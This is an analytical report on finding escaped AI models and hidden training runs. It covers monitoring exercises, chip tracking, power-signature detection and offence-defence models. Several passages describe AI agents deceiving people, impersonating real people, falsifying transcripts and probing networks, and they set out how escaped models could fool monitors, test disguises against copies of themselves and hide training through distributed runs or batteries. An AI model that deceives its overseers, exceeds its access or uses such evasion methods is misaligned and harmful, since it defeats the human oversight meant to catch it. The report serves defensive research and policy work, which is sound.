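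David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could also have read his notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's written reasoning. According to 80,000 Hours, Rein estimates that any single action by a misbehaving model would go unnoticed, but that the model would be caught within days, or at most weeks, because it would need many actions to achieve anything.

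The models were also poor at judging how to stay hidden. Rein collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and the best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. They made obvious mistakes, such as disguising commands in ways that made them more noticeable. A rogue deployment would also have to keep transcripts, command histories, cloud logs and billing records consistent, since any contradiction could give investigators a lead.

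Real incidents support this. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. However, the list covers only incidents that were discovered, and METR says it cannot rule out much worse ones. It also omits the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents falsified some of their transcripts.

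METR's 2026 findings do not refute its 2024 argument. An investigator inside a company can read the transcripts, check who started each job and suspend any account. Authorities searching for a hidden cluster can do none of this until they know whom to ask. A model that is bad at secrecy might be caught within days at Anthropic but last for months on rented chips whose owner never checks.

The judgement also dates from February and March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to eliminate in the following months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues wrote that capabilities were still improving rapidly. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The companies took part voluntarily, could withdraw without a public announcement and could redact private information. METR says it stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good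 relations with the companies influenced some decisions.

### Where hunters lose sight

**Private networks.** A model running on an organisation's own chips needs no cloud account or money for rent. Outsiders can see little more than the amount of encrypted traffic and any attacks on other networks. The owner can see much more but may have nobody watching, especially at a university or small company with a few servers and no night staff. More AI labour would help such owners a lot. One copy working an hour a day would cost about $1,050 a month at $35 an hour, and cheaper models could do the routine checks. But outside hunters would gain little from extra copies unless the owner shared its logs.

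**Uncooperative countries.** A model could rent chips from a provider whose government will not help foreign investigators. AI copies could still examine cross-border payments, attacks from the provider's IP addresses and chip export records. This might expose a large operation, since somebody has to buy thousands of chips and supply them with electricity, but ten rented chips would not be visible in this way. A thousand more analysts would mostly reexamine the same evidence, whereas one agreement to share customer records, or one informant at the provider, could reveal whether the model is there.

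**Open-weight models.** Hunters would also want to find copies of published models that run without an accountable owner, although these are not strictly escaped models. Such copies are harder to recognise. Finding Fable 5.2 in an unauthorised data centre is already evidence of theft or escape, but anyone may lawfully run a Qwen model, and a rogue copy can use the same file and software as a legitimate business.

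This difference strongly affects how many alerts are false. Suppose one in 100,000 servers runs a rogue model and a detector catches 90% of them. For a secret model with recognisable weights, the detector might wrongly flag one lawful server in a million, and about 90% of alerts would be real. For a published model, a detector that relied on suspicious behaviour might wrongly flag 1% of lawful servers, and only about one alert in 1,100 would be real.

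Keeping the strongest models secret does not fully avoid the problem. In Palisade's experiments, Opus 4.6 could not copy its own weights, but it could install a Qwen model on a hacked machine and leave it running. An agent that never escaped could therefore leave behind a weaker model that looked lawful.

More AI labour helps with published models, because copies could investigate each flagged server and check whether it attacks other machines, serves real customers or has a responsible owner. Most of this would require access to the provider's records. The copies could not establish who owns a server by email alone, since an AI agent can pose as a person. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The agent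 created fake accounts based on real people to lobby one of the project's maintainers, and when a bystander flagged the code as malicious, it denied this. The copies would need proof of identity that is harder to fake, such as a verified bank account or a meeting in person, and only providers or governments can require that.

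## Finding hidden training runs

An escaped model may need only a few rented chips to run, but training a powerful model takes thousands of chips running for months. Buying, housing, powering and cooling that many chips is hard to do in secret. AI copies can help examine the evidence, provided somebody has collected it and gives them access.

### Why training leaves physical traces

Laws and treaty proposals usually measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. The number of chips depends on that total and on how long the run lasts:

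chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes that an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second and that training achieves 40% of that. Including cooling, each chip draws about 1.6 kilowatts. The table applies these figures to runs of 90 days and two years. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations.

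| Total operations | Chips for 90 days | Power | Chips for two years | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 2.6 MW | 200 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 26 MW | 2,000 | 3.2 MW |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 260 MW | 20,000 | 32 MW |

A developer willing to spend two years on a training run needs only about an eighth of the hardware. At today's rate of progress this would be a bad plan, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Parshall puts the longest run worth starting at about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed progress sharply, the limit would rise to about two years. A successful treaty would make small, slow runs more attractive to anyone trying to evade it, but longer runs would also give investigators more time to find them.

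### Six sources of evidence

| Source | What it can show | Where it fails | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and inventories | Who bought the chips | Smuggled and resold chips | Complete records and physical counts |
| Satellite images | Large cooling equipment | Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Anything distinctive to see at small sites |
| Power use | A heavy, steady load, and perhaps the rhythm of training | Small sites inside much larger consumers | Fast meters and access to readings |
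| Network traffic | Regular exchanges between sites | Sites of almost any size, if the operator disguises the traffic | Records shared between providers |
| Inspections | Whether chips are present | When inspectors don't know where to look | Inspectors and the right to enter |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | Small, loyal teams | Insiders willing to talk |

Chip records are the broadest way to search for hidden training runs. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. If those were as fast as H100s, a tenth of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

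*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. AI copies could compare invoices, customs declarations and resale listings to find shipments whose records conflict. But a sales record shows only who bought a chip, so investigators need a physical count or a signal from the chip itself to learn where it is now.

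Satellite images work well for finding large sites and need nobody's permission. A data centre's most distinctive feature is its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and would have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

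One automatic image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Copies of a human-level AI could check new images of the whole world every week, but more checking would not identify sites that show no visible sign of what they are.

Network traffic is the weakest source of evidence. Inside a data centre, chips exchange data at 400 gigabits per second or more, but that traffic never leaves the building. If a developer splits the run between sites, some data has to travel over the internet. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that each site could manage with less than 40 megabits per second, which an average American home connection can carry. The traffic would be encrypted, and the operator could make its timing irregular without slowing the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised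 Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet at sites that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Cloud companies might still notice a run split between them if they compared their records. AI copies could easily make the comparison, but so far the obstacle is getting the companies to share the records.

People are a better source, at least against private developers. A run at hundreds of sites needs buyers, electricians and repair staff, any of whom might talk. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalty. He rates such programmes as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, because one country's programme cannot easily reach insiders at another government's projects. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025)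 judge that whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start with little preparation, while monitoring devices on or beside the chips still need a lot of research.

Copies can compare interview transcripts for contradictions, but they can't replace a technician who saw the machines. AI could make human witnesses a less useful source over time, because a developer that uses AI agents to run its training needs fewer people who know about it. The agents in OpenAI's July incident showed little inclination to report anything.

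Inspections can show whether a site of any size is hiding a training run, because a room full of AI chips is hard to explain away. But inspectors have to choose the right building. The power studies below suggest that searching for small training sites could take thousands of visits, whereas the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year in the 2010s.

### The power rhythm of training

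The owner of a known data centre may claim that it is answering users' requests when it is training a model. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a power meter outside the owner's control could reveal the training.

Chips that train a large model together all compute at the same time, then pause to exchange results. Their power use drops by about 30% during the pause, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Serving users may need as much power, but requests arrive and finish at different times, so the power use doesn't follow a regular cycle.

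The beat also drifts, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip and chips slow down when they overheat. A test that looks for one fixed frequency caught 98% of training runs with no drift but only 59% once the frequency wandered slightly. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a wandering signal. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and looks for the path through them that maximises

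V = (1/N) × [Σ L(j, k_j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|]

N is the number of frames, k_j is the path's frequency step in frame j, and L measures how far that frequency stands out from the others in the same frame. The second sum penalises jumps in frequency. A real training rhythm produces a strong line that moves slowly, so it scores well. In random noise, the strongest frequency jumps from frame to frame, so the penalties cancel most of the score.

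The data were simulated, because companies keep measurements of whole facilities private. Kimpson and colleagues used a published model of how training uses power and built their own for serving users. In each simulated data centre, one main job took 90% of the peak power and eight small training jobs ran in the background. The main job was training in half of the cases and serving users in the other half. The alarm threshold was set so that 1% of innocent five-minute readings would trigger it. At that threshold, the method caught every training run when the drift was small and 96% when it was largest.

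The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Parshall notes that about 85% of American commercial meters are smart meters, but these record only every 15 minutes or every hour, so no number of AI copies could find the rhythm in their records. Suitable meters and permission to install them are the scarce resources here.

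Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding training, such as adding random pauses or mixing it with other work. They tested these at 46 settings, and in 43 the method still caught at least 95% of five-minute readings. It was weakest against operators who varied how much work the chips did in each step. The strongest version of this trick hid 73% of five-minute readings. With longer monitoring, the method caught 44% of such runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped no matter how long the monitoring continued.

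This concealment makes the model learn less from each operation, although the chips run just as fast. In tests with a small language model, the strongest trick required 93% more computing to reach the same quality, or 81% more after careful tuning. Another version required 267% more, and the detection method caught every run that used it within six hours. The test model had only 30 million parameters, so the extra computing needed for a leading model could be quite different. A government might be willing to double its computing, but it would then need twice as many chips or twice as much time, which increases the risk of discovery by other means.

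A battery could disguise a training run more cheaply by charging during the pauses and discharging while the chips compute, so that a meter outside the data centre records a flat load. Data centres may install batteries anyway to protect the grid, so finding one is weak evidence of a hidden training run. Inspectors could put a meter between the battery and the chips, but they would again need access to the site.

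### Thirty false alarms a day

Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms if every data centre were monitored. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts worldwide. If all 30,000 had a suitable meter and a new test began at each one every day, innocent sites would cause about 30 false alarms a day, or 11,000 a year.

Each five-minute reading multiplies a site's running score, by about 0.7 if the reading looks typical of an innocent site and by as much as 35 if it looks very suspicious. The alarm goes off when the score passes 1,000. The 0.1% is the chance that an innocent site's score ever does so, no matter how long the test runs. But after months of innocent readings, the score is so close to zero that a training run starting then could go unnoticed for a long time. Restarting the test each morning prevents this, but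 it also gives every innocent site another 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day.

AI copies could easily handle thirty alarms a day. If each alarm took a copy six hours to investigate, the daily cost would be about $6,300 at $35 an hour. Many false alarms could also be ruled out without an investigation, because they rarely recur at the same site. An innocent site has less than a one-in-2,000 chance of triggering two or more alarms in a month, so only about 13 of the 30,000 sites would do so by chance.

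Some innocent sites would trigger an alarm every day, though, because the method detects a steady rhythm but not its cause. Some bulk processing jobs and some of the circuits that regulate a chip's power have a similar rhythm. A data centre allowed to do small training runs would trigger the alarm too. To clear these sites, the copies would need to see job records or have an inspector visit. A careful false explanation might fool every copy in the same way.

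### Searching for small sites

Parshall's study covers undeclared sites. It starts with 16 H100-equivalents, the largest group of chips that could go unregistered under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Such a site draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, so it could not plausibly run on a household's meter.

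A training site with its own commercial meter would stand out because it runs near its peak power all the time. Most businesses close at night, and their average power use is around half of their peak. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly average above 90% of their peak. An ordinary program could find such buildings in existing billing data, without thousands of AI copies.

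Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they had up to 4,000 sites, each using 20–40 kilowatts. BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80% by using about 9,000 devices to compare the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded. However, this method only detects electricity that nobody pays for, so it would miss a developer who pays the bill.

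A more careful developer would put the chips inside a factory or hospital that uses at least five times as much power. Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip site, and grid data alone can't show which ones hide something. Inspectors would have to visit. If K of N hosts contain a hidden site and inspectors choose n of them at random, they miss every site with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^K. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need

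n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K))

The table gives Parshall's results when inspectors have two years and the chips' memory does not limit the run. The worst case allows for small sites inside much larger hosts.

| Total operations | Hidden 16-chip sites | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

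The American workplace-safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of these numbers of visits are manageable. Larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites. A run of 10^25 operations is the difficult case, because finding it could require more visits than OSHA makes, and it would still exceed the threshold in European law.

AI labour could help a lot by shortening the list of possible hosts to inspect. The number of inspections needed is proportional to the number of possible hosts, so if AI copies used permits, deliveries and load records to correctly rule out 90% of them, finding a run of 10^26 operations would take about 265 visits a year instead of 2,649. A developer who learned how the copies choose would pick a host they tend to rule out, so some visits should stay random.

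These numbers depend on an inspector always recognising a hidden site on arrival. Finding one site may not end the run either, since some training methods can continue after losing part of their hardware. Parshall also assumes that nobody has falsified the power readings, and leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. Both choices are reasonable for a private developer in the United States, but much less so for a government hiding its own project.

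### Tracking chips or buildings

Because small sites are hard to find, some researchers would rather track the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) give three reasons in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

The data centres may be too ordinary to notice. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, and they think a government could hide several such clusters and train one model across them. Chips are also more closely tied to what the rules cover. When they wrote, more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI, so inspecting every data centre would mostly turn up nothing relevant, and some governments would refuse to open buildings that house classified networks. Finally, fewer than 20 factories make advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

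The data-centre counts in *How to Catch a GPU* support the first argument. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which inspectors could realistically visit. The number above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and inspectors would also have to distinguish a hidden site of that size from millions of mid-sized commercial buildings. Tracking new chips from the factory does not get harder in this way as the sites shrink.

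One way to track a chip after delivery is to have it answer signals from servers at known locations. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A few servers can confirm which country the chip is in. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. According to Rahman, much existing hardware also lacks the firmware this requires. AI copies could process replies from chips all over the world, but they would learn nothing about chips that never reply.

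Tracking therefore works much better for future chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors controlled all new production, they would need to search for hidden stock only once, when an agreement began, but that this search is the part most likely to fail. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring data-centre construction as well as chips, and this may be the only option for older chips.

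### Could a training site hide underwater?

A government might put its chips underwater, where satellites can't see them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It would need 150–200 megawatts and 75–100 steel pods spread over 1.7–9 hectares. Undersea cables can carry that much power, and seawater makes cooling easy.

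Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted training about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. People have to do common repairs by hand, such as unplugging a connector and cleaning it. The operator would need a lot of spare equipment and would still lose time.

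The site would be hard to detect once it was running. Currents would usually spread its heat too thinly for satellites to measure. Its transformers would hum, but a listening device would have to be within about 5–20 kilometres to pick up the hum, usually inside the country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

An undersea data center would be easiest to find during construction. Only about 60 ships can lay undersea cables, perhaps 20–30 of them suitable for heavy power cables, and the pods would probably come from a small number of shipyards. AI copies could monitor all those ships and shipyards around the clock at little cost, since the satellite images and ship-tracking data already exist. Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary-looking factory would be a more likely hiding place, because trucks could deliver the equipment and technicians could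 walk in.

### A shrinking target

Developers are learning to train one model at many locations, and better methods need less computing for the same result, so there is less to find at any one site.

In the most common form of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for a number of steps. The sites then average their changes and continue. Because the copies drift apart between exchanges, averaging loses some of what they learned, and more is lost with more sites. Rahman built a simulator to estimate the cost of a run in which every site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and a 100-megabit internet connection. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also wrote the draft treaty.

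| Total operations | Sites | Hardware cost | Rule with this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | MIRI's proposed ban |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | EU AI Act |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | California's SB 53 |

At 10^25 operations, spreading the run out costs about three times as much as doing it in one place, which many governments and companies could afford. The increase to $3.8 billion is less certain. Parshall reran the simulator with two corrections and a connection ten times as fast, and found that 10^26 operations would need only 298 sites under the treaty's limits. At Rahman's prices, the hardware would cost about $240 million.

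Both results go far beyond anything developers are known to have done. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of 10^26. The simulator may also overestimate what an evader could do, because it assumes an unlimited supply of fresh training data. Rahman is probably right that distributed training can get past the lower thresholds, but his figures for the highest one are rough.

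Regulators could make this kind of evasion more expensive. Rahman recommends limiting the memory of unregistered sites as well as their speed, because some older chips are slow but can hold a large model. A developer would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. More sites require more purchases and staff, which would give whistleblowers and auditors more chances to notice.

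Better training methods are harder to regulate. Rahman uses an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as do Scher and Thiergart. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. After a little over four years, a training run that now needs a 10,000-chip data centre, large enough for satellites to recognise, would fit in a 100-chip container. Scher and Thiergart also estimate that chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Together, these trends would cut the power needed a hundredfold in about three years for a developer able to get new chips. If AI takes over more of the research, the methods could improve even faster.

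*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that physical detection of leading training runs could become unreliable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Legal projects would also benefit from better methods, so a small hidden project might remain well behind the best models. That lag is reassuring only if a model has to lead the field to be dangerous. If any model above some fixed level of ability is dangerous, finding dangerous projects becomes harder every year. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research into better algorithms, but that research leaves even fewer physical traces than training does.

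### Which monitoring is in force

As of early December 2026, the main laws require developers to report on themselves, and the methods for finding those who don't are mostly proposals.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Requires transparency and incident reports from developers that train above 10^26 operations |
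| US chip export controls | In force since 2022 | Restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Ended in January 2025 | Required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations |
| Chip Security Act | Under negotiation in Congress | Would require checks on where exported chips are |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed by the Senate, as of May 2026 | Would reward people who report export violations |
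| MIRI's draft treaty | Proposal only | Would ban runs above 10^24 operations and register groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents |

Neither the EU law nor the Californian one bans training runs because of their size, so most hidden runs today would be ones that developers failed to report. Neither law requires data centres to have fast power meters. The draft treaty would go much further, with interviews, inspections and, in the version that Scher and colleagues published in 2025, sting operations against private groups collecting unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

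The Chip Security Act is the closest of these proposals to becoming law. It is one of three chip-security bills that Congress may include in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, has called the tracking requirement "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing.

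The bill might not produce much tracking. The version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and periodic audits (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that if audits follow a predictable schedule, the organisations being inspected could move incriminating items off-site beforehand. The department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

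Negotiators expected to publish the final text of the defence bill in December. Even if it includes the strongest version of the Act, the rules will cover only chips that companies export or transfer abroad. A developer training a forbidden model on chips bought and used inside the United States would not have to report where the chips are.

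## Offence and defence when both sides have AI

Rogue projects can use AI copies too. An escaped model could use them to break into more computers, and the owners of a hidden training run could have them look for weaknesses in a cover story before an inspector hears it.

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent it. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines it separately for each objective and form of conflict. Hunting rogue AI involves at least two such contests. When an escaped model breaks into a company to get chips, the model attacks and the company defends. The roles reverse when hunters search for the machines the model occupies, looking for a gap in its concealment. An advantage in one contest doesn't necessarily carry over to the other.

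### Why more effort may help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when both sides invest more. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A, while the defender finds and fixes D. If the two search independently, the defender has already fixed a share D/N of whatever the attacker finds, so on average

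usable flaws = A × (1 − D/N)

Neither side can find more than N. The table applies the formula to a system with ten flaws.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defender finds as many | Usable flaws if the defender finds three times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides make little effort to find flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort by both mostly gives the attacker more flaws that the defender hasn't fixed. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has fixed so many that further effort leaves the attacker with fewer it can use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. If the defender makes three times the attacker's effort, the stage where extra effort helps the attacker ends much sooner.

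Their other main model, of ground invasions, follows the same pattern. France's Maginot Line left part of the border uncovered, and in 1940 Germany attacked through the gap. A line along the whole border would have been far more than twice as useful as a line along half of it.

Defenders have to fix nearly every flaw, though, if an intruder needs only one. Suppose a large system has 1,000 flaws and the defender has fixed 990. An attacker who finds 100 of the 1,000 at random still has a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten unfixed flaws. Programmers also keep adding new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if their tools find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

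Some contests may never reach the stage that favours defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is likely when a warship tries to shoot down incoming missiles, because it cannot fill the sky with interceptors. If the attacker fires A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors, each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile, and each surviving missile has a chance Q of hitting, then

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

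If both sides double their missiles, the expected number of hits doubles too.

Spotting disguised activity looks more like missile defence than like fixing software. Suppose a rogue AI makes eight attempts to set up a new base, and three independent reviewers check each attempt, each with a 50% chance of recognising it. On average, one attempt succeeds. With ten times as many attempts and reviewers, ten succeed. If the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, even more would succeed. So a large increase in AI labour on both sides could eventually make computers much harder to break into and still leave more rogue projects undetected.

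*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that technologies have no built-in balance between offence and defence, and that strategy and geopolitics mostly determine their effects. This fits the search for rogue AI well, because the same searchers using the same model would find far more where cloud companies and governments had agreed to share records.

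### Every weakness or every alarm

Two common arguments about whether attackers have the advantage are both partly right, because they apply to different stages of an attack. One is that a defender must cover every weakness, while an intruder needs only one to get in. The other is that an intruder who gets in must then avoid every alarm.

An intruder needs 32 steps to take over The Last Ones, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test models. If each step had an independent 5% chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on, the intruder would finish unnoticed 19% of the time. If the chance were 1%, the intruder would finish unnoticed 72% of the time. Real alarms are less independent, because an intruder who knows what the monitoring software records may be able to avoid most of them at once.

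The reply also depends on someone acting in time. In July, OpenAI's staff saw the port sweep and let the run continue. Hugging Face's system rated its alert too low.

Repeated attempts help an ordinary criminal more than an escaped model. If each step carries a 5% chance of detection, an intruder that attacked 100 networks would finish unnoticed in about 19 and set off an alarm in the other 81. Those 19 successes may be enough for a thief, but a model that has to stay hidden would have left 81 leads. If the victims shared their logs, AI copies could quickly link the attacks by method or address.

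### More chips but more places to guard

The lawful side will probably have far more computing power than any escaped model, but must spread it across many targets. If the 5,650 copies from the earlier estimate guard 50,000 organisations that own AI chips, each organisation gets about 2.7 hours of one copy's time a day. An escaped model with ten copies would face 565 times as many defenders in total, but if all ten attacked one network, they would outnumber the average defence there by about 88 to 1.

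Attackers win in the same way in Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its forces in one place. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies ran a disinformation campaign that made Germany defend more of the coast. An escaped model could try something similar by setting off alarms at companies it wasn't targeting.

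The basic invasion model leaves out reinforcements that arrive during the battle. Copies of an AI would make good reinforcements, because a thousand of them could start work on a network minutes after the first alarm. This would require someone to notice the alarm, and the network's owner would need to have arranged the copies' access beforehand.

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives two reasons why defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers do (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). First, defenders of all kinds, including threat hunters, often get no clear signal that they have succeeded. Second, they work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

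This argument applies much more to stopping a project than to looking for one, because a copy that wrongly shuts down a hospital's servers could hurt people, while one that misreads a log wastes somebody's time. The NCSC suggests judging each use of automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, hunters could automate most of the reading, and perhaps some brief, reversible actions such as pausing a suspicious test.

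An escaped model can lie, steal passwords and damage other people's systems whenever that helps. Defenders who obey the law are more restricted, but they can ask cloud providers for customer records and get courts to freeze accounts, which the model cannot do. How much these powers make up for the restrictions depends on how quickly the defenders can use them.

### When hunter and hunted run the same model

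If a company's best model escapes, the most capable systems available to look for it may be copies of it. This should help the defenders in the search for software flaws, because copies are likely to find many of the same flaws as the escaped model. Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but they found that the defender does better as the discoveries overlap more.

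In the extreme case, where a model always finds the same flaws in the same order, the attacker would have only A − D usable flaws, or none if the defender had made at least as much effort. If there were ten flaws and each side found five, the attacker would have none to use, instead of the 2.5 expected if the two searches were independent. If the attacker found eight and the defender five, the attacker would have three instead of four. The side with more chips would find everything the other side found, so a well-funded company would have good reason to run its newest model on its own software before anyone could steal the weights.

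When an escaped model is hiding from AI monitors, the advantage may instead go to the escaped model. It can test a disguise in private by asking another copy of itself whether anything looks wrong. If 1% of its disguises reliably fooled that copy, it would have a better than 99% chance of finding one of them within 500 tries. METR found that models were bad at judging which ways of evading monitoring would work, but a model that can test its disguises doesn't need to predict which ones will work.

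Hunters could also rehearse the search. They could ask thousands of copies of the escaped model how they would hide, or let them escape inside a simulation, and then look for the traces they leave. This would work less well against a model that expected it, because the model could reject its first few ideas, though it would probably end up with a worse hiding place.

The hunters should keep secret which instructions and telemetry they use, and change them often, because the fugitive needs this information to rehearse realistically. A second model that the fugitive cannot obtain would also help. If it caught 90% of the disguises that fooled the first model, a rehearsed disguise would work one time in ten. Different models share many errors, so the second model would probably catch fewer than 90%.

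### AISI's hardest network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported how OpenAI's models performed on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI had deliberately left a way into its earlier networks but not into Zero Energy, which follows many standard defensive practices. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

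| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had the best result on the much weaker Last Ones network, completing the attack in three of ten attempts, according to AISI.

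Zero Energy is strong evidence that an escaped model of this quality could take over a well-configured network that nobody is watching. Attacking is also much cheaper than guarding. One copy watching a network all year at $35 an hour would cost about $307,000, the price of roughly 1,800 attacks at GPT-6.2 Astra's median. Defenders can spend less by running a copy only when cheaper software flags something, but they risk missing attacks that the software doesn't flag.

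The test provides little evidence about whether hunters would catch such a model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was monitoring the network or responding, so the models had no need to hide their activity. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more internal access than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

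Active defenders could make a large difference, but they would have to act quickly. The typical victim in Mandiant's data took 11 days to discover an intrusion, and a 15-hour attack would be over long before then. AI copies that read the logs continuously might notice it in time, but a human team that started work the next morning could be too late.

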